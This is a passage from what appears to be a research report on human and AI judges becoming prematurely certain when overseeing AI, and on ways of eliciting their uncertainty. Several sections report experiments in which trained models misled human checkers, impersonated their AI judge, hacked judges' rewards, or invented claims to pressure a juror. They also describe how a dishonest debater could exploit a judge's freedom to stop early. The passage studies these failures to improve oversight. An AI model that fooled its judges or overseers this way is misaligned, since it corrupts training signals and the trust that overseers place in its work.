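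Correcting the 99% to 88% leaves the wrong answer ahead but reduces its reward lead from 3.8 to 1.2. A developer might also ask for another opinion at 23% but not at 2%.

To make this correction, the developer needs a long record of each judge's answers to questions with known solutions. That record may go out of date, because the model's mistakes can become more convincing as it trains on the judges' verdicts. Judgments made with 99% confidence that used to be right 88% of the time may then be right less often.

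Confidence weighting made little difference in the one comparison with human debate judges. Carro and colleagues combined individual judgments into group decisions, and 65.3% were right with confidence weighting, compared with 62.5% with ordinary voting. The percentages fit a total of 72 groups, so weighting produced two more correct decisions, the same gain as before the judges read the debate.

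### When it pays to persuade early

If an AI system is rewarded according to the judge's final credence, and the judge can stop at any time, the system has an incentive to make the judge certain quickly. In the New York debates, Michael and colleagues scored each debater by the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final credence in that debater's answer. Debaters could see the judge's credence after every round and were not penalized for extra rounds.

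Suppose a debater defending the wrong answer raises the judge's credence to 97% with a quotation that looks decisive out of context. If the judge stops there, the debater scores −0.04. If the judge continues, the opponent has an 80% chance of supplying the context and cutting the credence to 10%, so the debater's expected score is −2.67. A debater whose quotation would look just as decisive after any reply gains almost nothing from an early stop. The judge's freedom to stop therefore helps the dishonest debater more than the honest one.

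The judge's scoring rule rewards honest credences, but a debater still benefits when the judge has a high credence in the debater's side. The judge's penalty for extra rounds strengthens this incentive, because a judge who is sure enough expects to lose points by continuing. If a debater can make the judge that sure, the judge will stop before the opponent can reply.

These debates can't show whether a model would learn to exploit the rule, because the debaters were people and a GPT-4 model that the researchers didn't train on the scores.

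Fixing the number of rounds would remove the reward for an early stop, but first impressions might still decide the result. In tests with AI judges on code and logic problems, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that most of the benefit of debate came from the critic's opening position, and that later rebuttals made verdicts neither better nor worse. If people respond the same way, a misleading opening could succeed even when the judge has to hear every reply.

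### How training made models better at misleading people

The most direct evidence with human judges comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small language models, now very old, to answer questions about long passages or write programs. Thirty-five people had three minutes to check each answer against its passage. Ten students had ten minutes to check each program and could run their own tests on it.

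RLHF hardly improved the models' accuracy, but it made their mistakes much more convincing. The table shows how often people accepted a wrong output.

| Task and source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, rewarded by a model of people's judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, rewarded by a model of general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
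| Programs, rewarded for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models cherry-picked or invented evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. People spent at least as long checking as before, so they hadn't become careless. Models trained on the correct answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

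After the model was trained with RLHF, people also accepted more of its wrong answers with 100% confidence. When they judged programs, the increase was mainly at 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues warn against treating these ratings as probabilities, because the researchers deliberately discouraged people from choosing 50%.

The payments for checking programs gave students a strong incentive to report premature 0s and 1s. A student earned $9 for being right with 100% confidence and $1 for being wrong with it. At 75% confidence, the payments were $4 and $2, and anyone who chose 50% got $2. A student who was only guessing could therefore expect $5 by claiming certainty, $3 by choosing 75% and $2 by honestly reporting 50%. For questions about passages, the payment depended only on whether the judgment was right, so people had no financial reason to exaggerate their confidence or to report it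 carefully.

### Recent experiments with AI judges

Later experiments have followed the process more closely by using an AI judge instead of a human one. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Gemini 2.5 Flash model learned to solve mathematics problems using rewards from a weaker Gemini model. The reward was the average of eight verdicts from this same judge, which reduces random error but not systematic error. The trained model's reward kept rising after its accuracy had peaked and begun to fall.

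The model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. These comments appeared in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training. Meanwhile, the judge's evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although the researchers never altered the judge. This resembles premature closure, because the model's answers led the judge to examine them less. But the researchers don't report how confident the judge was, and it may have been uncertain even when its evaluations were short.

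Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer, but critics can exploit a judge too. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues also tried rewarding a critic for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. This critic learned slowly, even though the same model could learn to recognise correct solutions. They suspect that the judge's feedback was too noisy or that the judge was stubborn, in which case an early mistake would be hard to correct even with an honest critic.

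Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained much smaller models on school mathematics without any KL penalty. Under one judge, the share of answers accepted rose from 57% to 91% while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. Under another, acceptance reached 100% and accuracy fell to 2%. Judges that were initially better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones were generally harder to fool. But even the strongest judge in the main experiments accepted a solution that correctly found three numbers, 5, 8 and 28, then gave their sum as 31.

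Wang's judges rated each finished answer once. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) instead rewarded a model for changing another model's credence over a conversation. The first model played the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, with no defence lawyer, and the second played a juror who started with a 10% credence in conviction. The prosecutor was rewarded by how much the juror's credence had risen after three rounds.

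Before training, the juror finished at an average of 59% with one prosecutor model and 47% with another. After training, both prosecutors brought the juror to 96%. The 100 test cases were the same before and after, so the increase can't have come from the evidence on file. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six, and the prosecutors pressured the juror more, for example by urging it to "update your belief".

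This is the clearest demonstration that rewarding a model for the judge's credence can produce unjustified certainty. When Wei and colleagues asked the prosecutors whether their claims were true, the prosecutors often failed to recognise the ones they had invented, so the inventions weren't always deliberate lies. Further training made the prosecutors worse at recognising them. Training them to spot inventions almost perfectly barely reduced the misleading tactics they used. Subtracting reward for each type of misleading tactic cut the number of types by more than half, but it also made the prosecutors less persuasive than those trained without the penalty. The same AI model played the juror and identified the tactics, so it may have missed tactics that also worked on it as a juror.

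### What remains untested with people

These AI judges may be a poor guide to how people would behave. A person would probably notice an answer made to look as if the judge had written it. But people might be more vulnerable to flattery, or to a quotation that appeals to what they already believe.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tested human judges with debate arguments aimed at their cognitive biases. Judges who relied on physical evidence tended to be more accurate, though the sample was small. Judges who expressed uncertainty in their written explanations were not clearly more or less accurate than those who didn't, so a developer couldn't have found the mistakes by looking for hesitant wording.

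Wen and colleagues showed that a trained model can get people to accept more wrong answers, but those people gave a single judgment within a fixed time limit. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model would learn to make people certain after the first argument, or whether people would then stop before hearing the reply. The researchers also didn't train another model on the mistaken judgments, so the experiment doesn't show how much those judgments would have distorted later training.

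### Faults that nobody reports

The same mistakes can lead people to overrate a model when they assess it. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, human approval rose by 14.3 percentage points after RLHF, but the programs hardly improved. A developer who used human approval to compare the model before and after RLHF would have reported substantial progress.

Premature certainty is especially hard to detect when a reviewer decides that an output has no fault. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs, 20 of which are faulty, and sends an expert any output that seems more than 5% likely to be faulty. The expert receives 60 outputs and finds 15 of the faulty ones. The other five never reach the expert, because the reviewer thought each was only 1% likely to be faulty and approved it.

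The record will show 15 faults, 45 false alarms and no missed faults. The developer will estimate a fault rate of 1.5% instead of 2%, and the reviewer will learn only that they raise too many alarms. The expert would have corrected a mistaken 99% estimate of a fault, but a mistaken 1% estimate goes uncorrected because nobody looks at the output again.

A credence near zero can still be reasonable here. Only 2% of the outputs are faulty, so a reviewer who knows this starts at 2%, and evidence of about 2 to 1 against a fault is enough to lower the credence to 1%. Whether to approve the output then depends on the stakes. If missing a fault does 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary check, the reviewer should send on any output with a credence above about 1%. That means approving at 0.5% and sending on at 3%, which a reviewer who rounds both to zero can't do.

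Rare faults are also hard to look for. UK AISI notes that people auditing AI systems may see work that is nearly all harmless, which makes it difficult to stay attentive. They may also be unfamiliar with the code they are checking.

To find the missed faults, someone has to recheck outputs that the reviewer approved. An expert who recognises every fault and rechecks a random 100 of the 940 approved outputs has only a 43% chance of finding at least one of the five. Rechecking 300 raises the chance to 85%. An expert with the same blind spot as the reviewer would find none of them, even after rechecking all 940.

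## Which ways of asking keep uncertainty on the record?

No way of asking has reliably stopped people from becoming certain too early, but some ways record much more of their uncertainty than others. People record the most uncertainty when they are asked for a probability after every round and scored with a rule that heavily penalizes unjustified extremes. The main objection is that asking for a probability partway through can change people's later judgments.

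### What exaggeration costs

Suppose a judge's answers are right 88% of the time, as the most confident answers were in New York's debates between people. If the judge reports 99% instead of 88%, their average logarithmic score falls by 0.28 bits and their average Brier score worsens by 0.012. The two rules use different units, so the table also compares each loss with what the judge gains by reporting 88% rather than 50%.

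| Reported credence | Logarithmic loss (bits) | Share of the gain lost | Brier loss | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 12% | 0.005 | 3% |
| 99% | 0.28 | 60% | 0.012 | 8% |
| 99.9% | 0.67 | 142% | 0.014 | 10% |
| 100% | Infinite | All of it | 0.014 | 10% |

Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for misreporting is the square of the difference between the reported credence and the judge's actual credence, so a judge who is already exaggerating adds little to it by rounding up to 100%. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty depends on how much probability the judge leaves for the other answer. Going from 99% to 99.9% cuts that probability to a tenth, which adds 3.3 bits to the penalty whenever the other answer proves right.

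This severity makes individual scores erratic. Suppose a judge has averaged −0.50 over 20 judgments and then gives 99.9% to a wrong answer. The average drops to −0.95, close to what the judge would have scored by entering 50% every time. An error in the answer key would lower the average just as much, even though the judge was right.

A scoring rule can also only encourage people to report what they believe. However harsh the rule is, a judge who believes 99% expects a worse score from entering 88%. The New York judges were overconfident at the top of the scale even under the logarithmic rule. After deductions for extra rounds, their scores averaged below −1 in three of the four settings, so they would have scored higher by entering 50% and leaving immediately. However, they had little at stake, because Michael and colleagues paid them by the hour regardless of their score.

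### When explaining the rule makes answers worse

People don't always report honestly under a proper rule, and explaining the rule can make this worse. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, told students the probability that an experimenter had picked a red urn rather than a blue one, then asked them to report it. Under a rule based on the Brier score, a student who reported q for red would win $8 with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn was red and 1 − q² if it was blue.

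All the students learned that an accurate answer gave them the best chance of winning. One group of about 60 also saw the chance of winning for each possible answer, and 41.5% of their reports were wrong, compared with 21.7% among students who didn't see those chances. When the true probability wasn't 50%, students who saw the chances moved their answer towards 50% in 28% of reports, compared with 6% for the others.

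The likely reason is that hedging seems to give up little. For someone who is 99% sure of red, reporting 89% lowers the chance of winning from 99.99% to 98.79% if the urn is red, and raises it from 2% to 21% if the urn is blue. Overall, the chance of winning falls by one percentage point. Students in another group, who saw only their chances of winning after each round, discovered this for themselves. Their rate of wrong reports rose from 22% in the first two rounds to 34% in the last two.

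A pull towards 50% improves the record of a judge who is too certain, but not their judgment. Someone who is 99% sure and reports 89% will still stop looking for evidence. The pull would also make reports less accurate when a judge's 99% was justified.

These results may not carry over fully to debates, because the probabilities ranged only from 20% to 80% and the logarithmic rule penalises hedging more than the Brier score does. Someone who believes 99% but reports 89% loses 13% of the expected gain over reporting 50%, compared with 4% under the Brier score. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the pull towards the centre, but it reanalyses the original data and adds no new participants.

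A calculator that showed students their overall chance of winning removed the pull towards the centre, although about a third of reports were still wrong. Danz and colleagues got better results with the simplest approach, which was to tell students that honesty paid best and offer the details on request. Only one of the 60 students in that group asked for them. Payment itself may matter less than economists have assumed. In *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared complex payment rules with simple unpaid questions and found that the payment rules did not always produce better data.

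### Scoring the last credence or all of them

Only the final credence counted towards a New York judge's score, so a judge who had already decided to continue could enter any number without penalty. A misleading number might provoke a better argument, and the judge who entered 1% after threatening to vote against a GPT-4 consultant may have been doing this. Michael and colleagues argue that judges had no reason to mislead the debaters on earlier turns, because the scoring rule is proper on every turn, but this holds only for a judge who might stop on that turn.

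Scoring every credence gives judges a reason to take each one seriously. Suppose the opening statements warrant 80% and a judge enters 99%. If that credence is scored, the judge loses an expected 0.62 bits. If the judge gives four credences and the experimenter scores one at random, the expected loss is 0.15 bits, three times the New York penalty for an extra round. Danz and colleagues used a similar method. Their students gave a probability before seeing any evidence and after each of two draws from the urn, and the researchers paid for one of these three answers in two of the ten rounds.

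If judges can choose when to stop, the experimenter has to combine their scores carefully. Logarithmic scores are never positive, so adding them up would encourage judges to stop even sooner, while averaging them would encourage some judges to continue for no reason. For example, a judge who starts at 50% and goes to 97% expects an average score of −0.60. Two more turns at 97% would raise that average to −0.40, which would more than offset two penalties of 0.05, even if the judge learned nothing.

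A better method is to fix the number of scored turns in advance and carry the judge's last credence forward, as the Good Judgment Project did each day with its forecasts. If a judge stops at 99% after the opening statements, that 99% is scored for every remaining round. This would not remove overconfidence, since the project's forecasters were still too sure of their extreme forecasts, though they were graded with the more lenient Brier score.

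### Scales, caps and the last five points

A well-calibrated judge who is 96% sure will be wrong eight times as often as one who is 99.5% sure, but their answers look almost the same on many forms.

| Response format | Judge who is 96% sure | Judge who is 99.5% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Five-point scale | Probably "completely confident" | "Completely confident" |
| Probability capped at 95% | 95% | 95% |
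| Whole percentages capped at 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Chance of being wrong | 1 in 25 | 1 in 200 |
| Log-odds (base 2) | 4.6 | 7.6 |

Asking for a "1 in N" chance of being wrong suits reviewers who look for rare faults, because they need to distinguish 0.5% from 3%. A slider spaced by log-odds can also separate such small chances, and it needn't mention logarithms if its designer labels equal steps 50%, 80%, 94%, 98.5%, 99.6% and 99.9%. On a slider from 0.1% to 99.9%, values above 95% would take up more than a quarter of the length, compared with a twentieth on an ordinary slider.

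People might also use that extra room just because the form offers it. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) found in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* that dividing a temperature scale into different intervals changed how wide a range people's answers implied. People's very long odds are unreliable, so a finer scale may record distinctions that don't reflect real differences in accuracy.

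If stated confidence is capped at 99%, the logarithmic score for a single mistake can't fall below −6.64 bits. A judge who is always right and would have entered 100% loses only 0.014 bits per judgment under that cap, and 0.074 bits under a 95% cap. For the judge who feels 99% sure but is right 88% of the time, a 95% cap reduces the loss due to exaggeration from 0.28 bits to 0.05.

Capping the confidence a judge can enter doesn't change how sure the judge feels. A judge who feels 99% sure will still want to stop at the same point, and the cap hides this from anyone studying the record. One solution is to cap the score instead and let judges enter whatever they like. Nothing would then discourage a judge from entering 100% rather than 99%, so an analyst should treat differences between entries above the cap as rough.

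If a form lets people answer 0% or 100%, the analyst may have to choose a cap later. In *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, Qiao and Lagnado asked people how likely each piece of evidence would be if a defendant was guilty and if she was not. They changed answers of 0% to 0.1% and answers of 100% to 99.9%, because Bayes' rule can otherwise require dividing by zero. Suppose a juror who is 20% sure of guilt thinks a piece of evidence is 50% likely if the defendant is guilty and 0% likely if she is innocent. Changing the zero to 0.1% implies that the juror should now be 99% sure of guilt, while changing it to 1% implies 93%.

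### Ranges and full distributions

An overseer estimating how many of a report's 40 citations are false could give a range instead of a single number. People's ranges are usually too narrow. Haran and colleagues asked 103 people for a range that they were 90% sure would contain the high temperature in Pittsburgh a month later, and only 74% of the ranges did.

The same people also assigned a probability to each of nine temperature intervals, which had to total 100%. The researchers calculated a 90% range from these probabilities, and it contained the true temperature 88% of the time. In a second experiment, with 116 people, ranges calculated from full distributions contained the answer 74% of the time, compared with only 29% for ranges that people stated directly. The midpoints were no closer to the truth. Haran and colleagues think that filling in every interval made people consider temperatures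 they would have overlooked.

Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that the form itself had produced the wider ranges. People given a box for every outcome may feel obliged to put something in the boxes for outcomes they consider impossible. In ten experiments, the researchers therefore asked participants for a best guess, had some of them fill in a distribution, and measured everyone's confidence in the guess the same way.

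Asking people to fill in a probability distribution usually made them more confident, though the researchers had expected it to make them less so. In one experiment, 583 American football fans predicted how many points a team would score. The fans thought they had a 60.5% chance of being within five points, but only 37.7% of their predictions were. Fans who filled in a distribution put their chance about four percentage points higher than fans who gave only a best guess. A study of 1,816 people found an increase of about the same size, whether they filled in the distribution before or after guessing, and their guesses were no more accurate. Two other experiments found no clear effect.

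Hu and Simmons conclude that allocating the probabilities reinforces what people already believe. They also found wider ranges, as Haran and colleagues had, so the same exercise can widen a person's range while making them more confident in their best guess. The range seems to be a poorer guide to what people believe than their ratings of their own confidence. Its width barely predicted whether the football fans would bet on their guesses, and the ratings predicted this somewhat better.

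Overseers may also give narrow ranges because they want to be useful. Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author point out that "between 1 million and 1 billion" is certain to include the population of the UK but gives the listener very little information. Someone who says "between 60 and 80 million" may know they could be wrong.

In a debate between two answers, a single credence gives the full distribution, so this dispute matters mainly for open-ended checks. But a debate form could include a third box for "the question is faulty". Currently, a judge who is sure about the story but doubts the question has to express both opinions in one number. Michael and colleagues attributed 13% of the mistaken verdicts in debates between people to bad questions.

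### How much evidence is still missing

Two judges can both be 80% sure, one after reading a single quotation and the other after five rounds of argument. The first has much more to learn, but you can't tell that from their credences. A form could ask separately how firm each credence is.

After people stated a probability, Chan and colleagues measured how sure they were of it by offering them a choice between two bets. One paid $3 if the stated probability was within three percentage points of the correct one, and the other paid $3 with a known chance. The chance at which a person switched to the second bet showed how sure they were. Participants were surprisingly overconfident about their ability to apply Bayes' rule, so a judge's rating of how firmly they hold a credence may need checking as much as the credence itself.

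Overseers can't make the same bet, because nobody knows the correct credence for a debate. Judges could instead estimate on a form how likely another round is to change their credence by at least 20 points. If a judge continues, an analyst can compare the estimate with what happens. The estimate can also show immediately that a judge's views are inconsistent. A judge who is 95% sure can't rationally expect more than a 10% chance of falling to 50%, so a judge who puts that chance at 30% shouldn't be 95% sure.

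Paying judges for getting this prediction right would be unwise, since a judge who predicted no movement could refuse to move. The experimenter could instead score the prediction against how far a second judge moves when reading the same debate.

### Labels that carry doubt

A soft label records an annotator's probabilities instead of a single choice. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, tested soft labels on 1,000 small, mostly ambiguous photographs. Their 248 annotators gave the most likely category and its probability, a second category if they wished, and any categories they considered definitely wrong.

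An earlier project collected one choice each from about 51 people per image and used the proportions as the label. Collins and colleagues collected soft labels from about six people per image, and models trained on these performed almost as well, with a prediction error of 1.37, compared with 1.33 for the earlier labels and 2.03 for ordinary single labels. However, each soft label took much longer to collect, so using fewer annotators doesn't necessarily save money.

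Their form also helped to detect certainty that people didn't quite mean. Some annotators gave 100% to their top one or two categories but didn't mark all the others as impossible. Collins and colleagues inferred that these annotators didn't mean 100% literally, and reserved a little probability for the categories left open. An overseer's form could include the same check by having the overseer state a credence and then list any findings that would overturn it.

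The same approach could work for preferences between two AI outputs, where binary choices can make the data look more certain than any judge was. A model trained on judges' credences with the usual cross-entropy loss minimizes that loss by predicting their average. But a soft label preserves only the doubt that a judge reports, so if a judge reports 99% confidence prematurely, the label will be 99% too.

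### Does asking change the judgment?

Writing down an early opinion can make people stick to it. In *Information Processing and Commitment*, Falk and Zimmermann (2018) asked some people to write down an estimate before they received more information. These people's final beliefs were substantially less accurate than those of people who hadn't written one down, which Falk and Zimmermann attribute to an internal desire to be consistent.

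Receiving evidence in pieces may strengthen this commitment. Jonas, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that after making a preliminary decision, people preferred to read information that supported it, and more so when the information came one piece at a time. The researchers proposed that receiving information this way keeps people focused on their decision and makes them more committed to it.

This could have affected the people who researched GPT-4's answers for Recchia and colleagues, since they had all given credences before they began. That commitment may have caused some of the later rise in their confidence in wrong answers.

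In other experiments, frequent questions had nearly the opposite effect, leading people to give the latest evidence too much weight. Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed an explanation in 1992. As Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues describe it in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, people start from their current belief and adjust it for each new piece of evidence, and the same contrary evidence has more impact when the current belief is higher.

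Suppose a judge starts out 50% confident in an answer, then moves halfway towards 100% after an argument for it and halfway towards 0% after an argument against it. If the supporting argument comes first, the judge goes to 75% and then to 37.5%. If the opposing argument comes first, the judge goes to 25% and then to 62.5%. Under Bayes' rule, equally strong arguments for and against the answer would return the judge to 50% in either order.

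Qiao and Lagnado tested the effect of frequent questions by giving 159 people a criminal case with four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. People who judged the defendant after every piece gave a 67% probability of guilt when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence came last. Order had no significant effect on people who judged only after each complete set. In a second study, 93 people judged the first set piece by piece and the second as a whole, and order again had no significant effect.

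Training may not stop people from giving recent evidence too much weight. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found that people still did this after training meant to help them understand the task.

Yet the people who answered after every piece of evidence followed Bayes' rule more closely. Qiao and Lagnado calculated what each person should have believed, given their previous credence and how strong they thought the new evidence was. The piece-by-piece answers were close to these predictions. Among people who judged whole sets with the defence last, the average answer was 50%, when their own assessments implied 63%.

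These findings are compatible. People may have judged the same piece of evidence to be stronger when it came later, then updated correctly on that mistaken assessment. Errors too small to detect at each step could also have added up. Either way, people can update consistently with their own assessments and still reach an unsound verdict.

The New York format offers some protection against the effects of speaking order. Judges saw both debaters' new speeches together before entering a credence, rather than entering one after each speech. The experimenters also assigned the correct answer to debater A or B at random, so any advantage from speaking last shouldn't favour wrong answers over right ones on average. But a judge who can stop at any time may do so just after an impressive speech, when its influence is greatest.

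The evidence doesn't yet show whether commitment or recency would dominate in a debate. An experimenter could ask a random half of the judges for interim credences and the rest for only a final one, then compare the two groups' accuracy. Even if asking for interim credences did some harm, a project could ask only a small random sample of judges for them, to learn when certainty develops.

### Should the debaters see the number?

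Showing debaters the judge's credence, as in the New York experiment, helps an honest debater notice when the judge has misunderstood something. In early trials without input from judges, debates were confusing and often ended too soon, because honest debaters overestimated how convincing they had been.

But a dishonest debater can use the judge's reported credence too. A jump from 60% to 90% shows the debater which argument worked, and a credence near 97% shows that the judge is about to stop. Reporting a credence also gives the judge a reason to bluff. In feedback sessions, participants advised judges to confront consultants with a story that favoured the other answer, because this made consultants try harder to find evidence against it. Reporting a false credence might have the same effect, but the record would then no longer show what the judge believed.

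Judges could keep most of the benefit by explaining their doubts and asking questions in words, while entering their credence where only the experimenter can see it. A judge who writes "I'm nearly convinced" would still reveal roughly what it is. Privacy also wouldn't stop earlier answers from influencing judges if, as Falk and Zimmermann found, the desire to be consistent is internal. And hiding the number during a debate doesn't keep it from the AI system if the developer later uses it as a reward.

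## Which procedures keep a judgment open, and do they work?

Several procedures make judgments more accurate, but few trials have checked whether they also stop people from becoming too sure. The best-supported procedure is to have several people judge separately and then vote, which doesn't require any of them to keep an open mind. Nobody seems to have tested the simplest proposal, a compulsory extra round of deliberation.

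### A compulsory extra round

After reading the New York debates that judges got wrong, Michael and colleagues suggested requiring judges to hear at least one more round after the first, and another whenever they switch sides. Under this rule, the Venus judge would have had to read a reply before giving a verdict.

The rule could have affected about eight of the 24 debates between people that ended in a wrong verdict. If the extra round had corrected all eight and overturned no correct verdicts, accuracy would have risen from 84% to 90%. If it had corrected half of them, accuracy would have been 87%. The rule would not have prevented other mistakes. For example, the judge who went from 65% to 25% to 67% heard another round after that last switch, then went to 99% on the wrong answer.

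Khan and colleagues came closest to testing whether a fixed number of rounds helps. They set their debates at three rounds, partly because the New York judges had stopped too early. This let debaters criticise their opponents in the second round and answer criticism in the third. The judges were right 88% of the time, which was higher than in New York, but this is not evidence that fixing the rounds helped, because the debaters and judges were different and no group was free to stop early.

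Experiments with AI judges give mixed results. When Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed about the same, while the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo became much less accurate after the second round. Both models are now very old. Kenton and colleagues let a model reply to its critic, which kept a deliberately weakened judge reliable for longer but made no difference to their normal judge. An extra round may help most when the judge can't work out the answer alone and the debaters still have something new to say.

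A judge can also hear another round without properly considering it. The mock jurors heard all the evidence but still interpreted much of it in favour of the side they preferred.

Michael and colleagues also suggested a larger reward for being right. In the web-research experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who didn't get the AI's suggestions were right 74% of the time with or without a $15 bonus for each correct answer. But the two groups got different instructions, and the researchers didn't assign the bonus at random, so this is only weak evidence that money doesn't help.

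### Considering the opposite

A procedure can make people think about how they might be wrong instead of making them wait. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested this on people who were weighing new evidence about social issues or testing a first impression of someone's personality. They either told people to consider the opposite possibility or gave them materials that made it more noticeable. Considering the opposite reduced bias more than being told to be as fair and unbiased as possible. One reason may be that people who already think they are being fair see nothing to change when told to be fair, whereas considering the opposite gives them a specific task.

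In the closest test in AI oversight, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people question GPT-3.5. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers.

| Result | No arguments | Arguments for both answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average move towards the AI's answer (natural log-odds) | 1.60 | 1.07 |
| Where that move would take someone who started at 50% | 83% | 74% |
| Final accuracy | 69% | 73% |
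| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.329 | 0.376 |

People who read both arguments moved less towards the AI's answer, and they were more accurate when the AI was wrong. But their overall accuracy was not significantly higher, and their Brier scores were worse.

The two accuracy results are consistent because the AI was wrong on only a quarter of the problems. A gain of 16 percentage points on those problems would raise overall accuracy by four points, the difference in the table. Each group gave only 384 answers, so a four-point difference could easily be due to chance.

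The Brier scores are harder to explain. (They probably run from 0 to 2, because on a scale from 0 to 1, people who were 100% sure of every answer and right 69% of the time would have scored 0.31, better than either group.) Recchia and colleagues point out that the people who saw no arguments were more confident in the AI's answers, and the AI was usually right, so their confidence usually improved their scores.

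That can't be the whole explanation, because a little more doubt about every answer would have improved the score. If the AI is right three times in four, someone who always gives its answer 75% instead of 85% improves their score from 0.198 to 0.188 on the scale from 0 to 1. The extra doubt must have been uneven, and it may have fallen mostly on the AI's correct answers. The table shows how this could happen over 40 made-up problems, using the same scale.

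| | Confidence in the AI's answer on the 30 it gets right | Confidence in the AI's answer on the 10 it gets wrong | Person's correct answers | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 90% | 70% | 30 | 0.130 |
| Arguments for both answers | 70% | 60% on eight, 45% on two | 32 | 0.150 |

The second person rejects two of the AI's mistakes but loses more by doubting its 30 correct answers. An overseer who mainly wants to catch mistakes might accept that loss. A developer who uses the credences as rewards would get a weaker signal in favour of correct answers.

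The gain in cases where the AI was wrong came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated. The other planned measures of calibration showed no difference between the groups. But Recchia and colleagues note a similar pattern in an earlier experiment with weak AI judges. Adding an opposing argument helped those judges when the AI under review was wrong but made them less accurate when it was right.

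### Reflection and checklists in medicine

Deliberate reflection, which Silvia Mamede and colleagues developed for doctors, is a more demanding version of considering the opposite. As *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* explains, the doctor gives a first diagnosis, then lists the findings that support it, those that count against it, and the expected findings that are missing. The doctor then does the same for some alternatives before choosing. Two reviews ranked deliberate reflection among the most consistently successful ways to improve diagnostic accuracy. It gives doctors a specific task, unlike the training in recognising biases that Norman doubts.

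Reflection may improve the diagnosis without making doctors' confidence more accurate. In *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* (Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues, 2019), 61 final-year students in Brazil had 30 seconds to diagnose each of 12 skin conditions from a photograph. One group then reflected on each case for three and a half minutes, while the other looked for medical words in a puzzle. The final diagnoses were right 49.7% of the time with reflection and 38.4% without it.

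The true benefit was probably about half that difference, because the reflecting group was already ahead on its first diagnoses. Its accuracy rose by 3.8 points during reflection, while the other group's fell by 2.1. Neither confidence nor overconfidence differed significantly between the groups.

Reflection also failed to correct students' overconfidence on the harder cases. On the six easier cases, students who had reflected were underconfident by 8 points, while the others were overconfident by 6. On the six harder cases, both groups were overconfident by more than 35 points. The researchers classified cases as easier or harder based on these same students' performance, which exaggerates the contrast. Even so, a judge with this pattern would be too hesitant about clear cases while remaining far too confident about difficult ones.

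A larger experiment found no benefit. Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, gave 186 students four written cases. Students who gave their first impression were right 47% of the time. Those who reflected on two alternatives were right 42% of the time, and those asked for six were right 41%, though these differences could be due to chance. Confidence hardly changed either.

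Reflection changed 70 of the students' diagnoses, 30 from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong. The right diagnosis was on the students' lists in about 70% of cases, but they couldn't tell that it was the right one. Keeping several possibilities open doesn't help much if someone doesn't know which findings distinguish them. Lambe and colleagues suggest that students may already reason slowly and analytically, so more experienced doctors might benefit more from reflection.

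Checklists can supply some of the missing knowledge. In the randomised experiment *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (2021), a list of possible causes of the patient's symptom could improve accuracy only if it included the correct diagnosis. The lists didn't change how people gathered evidence, so they seem to have helped people interpret what they found rather than search for longer. Other checklists contain general questions. TWED, for example, described in the review *Toward Safer Diagnoses* (2026), prompts doctors to ask what else the problem could be and whether they have enough evidence.

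An overseer could likewise use a list of common faults in AI answers, such as a quotation taken out of context or a legal rule applied to the wrong kind of case. But if the medical result carries over, the list would do little to help the overseer catch faults that nobody thought to include, and a capable AI system might learn to make those mistakes.

### Intelligence analysis and forensic science

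Intelligence agencies teach a method called analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst draws up a table with the hypotheses along the top and the evidence down the side, marks how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis, and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. The aim is to stop analysts from collecting support for their first idea.

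Trials of the method have been discouraging. Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use it or not. Those who used it skipped some steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent and less accurate. Christopher Karvetski and Mandel (2020) tested it on 227 people, using evidence of varying reliability. Those who used the method were no better than those who didn't at giving probabilities that fitted together logically, and both groups were too cautious.

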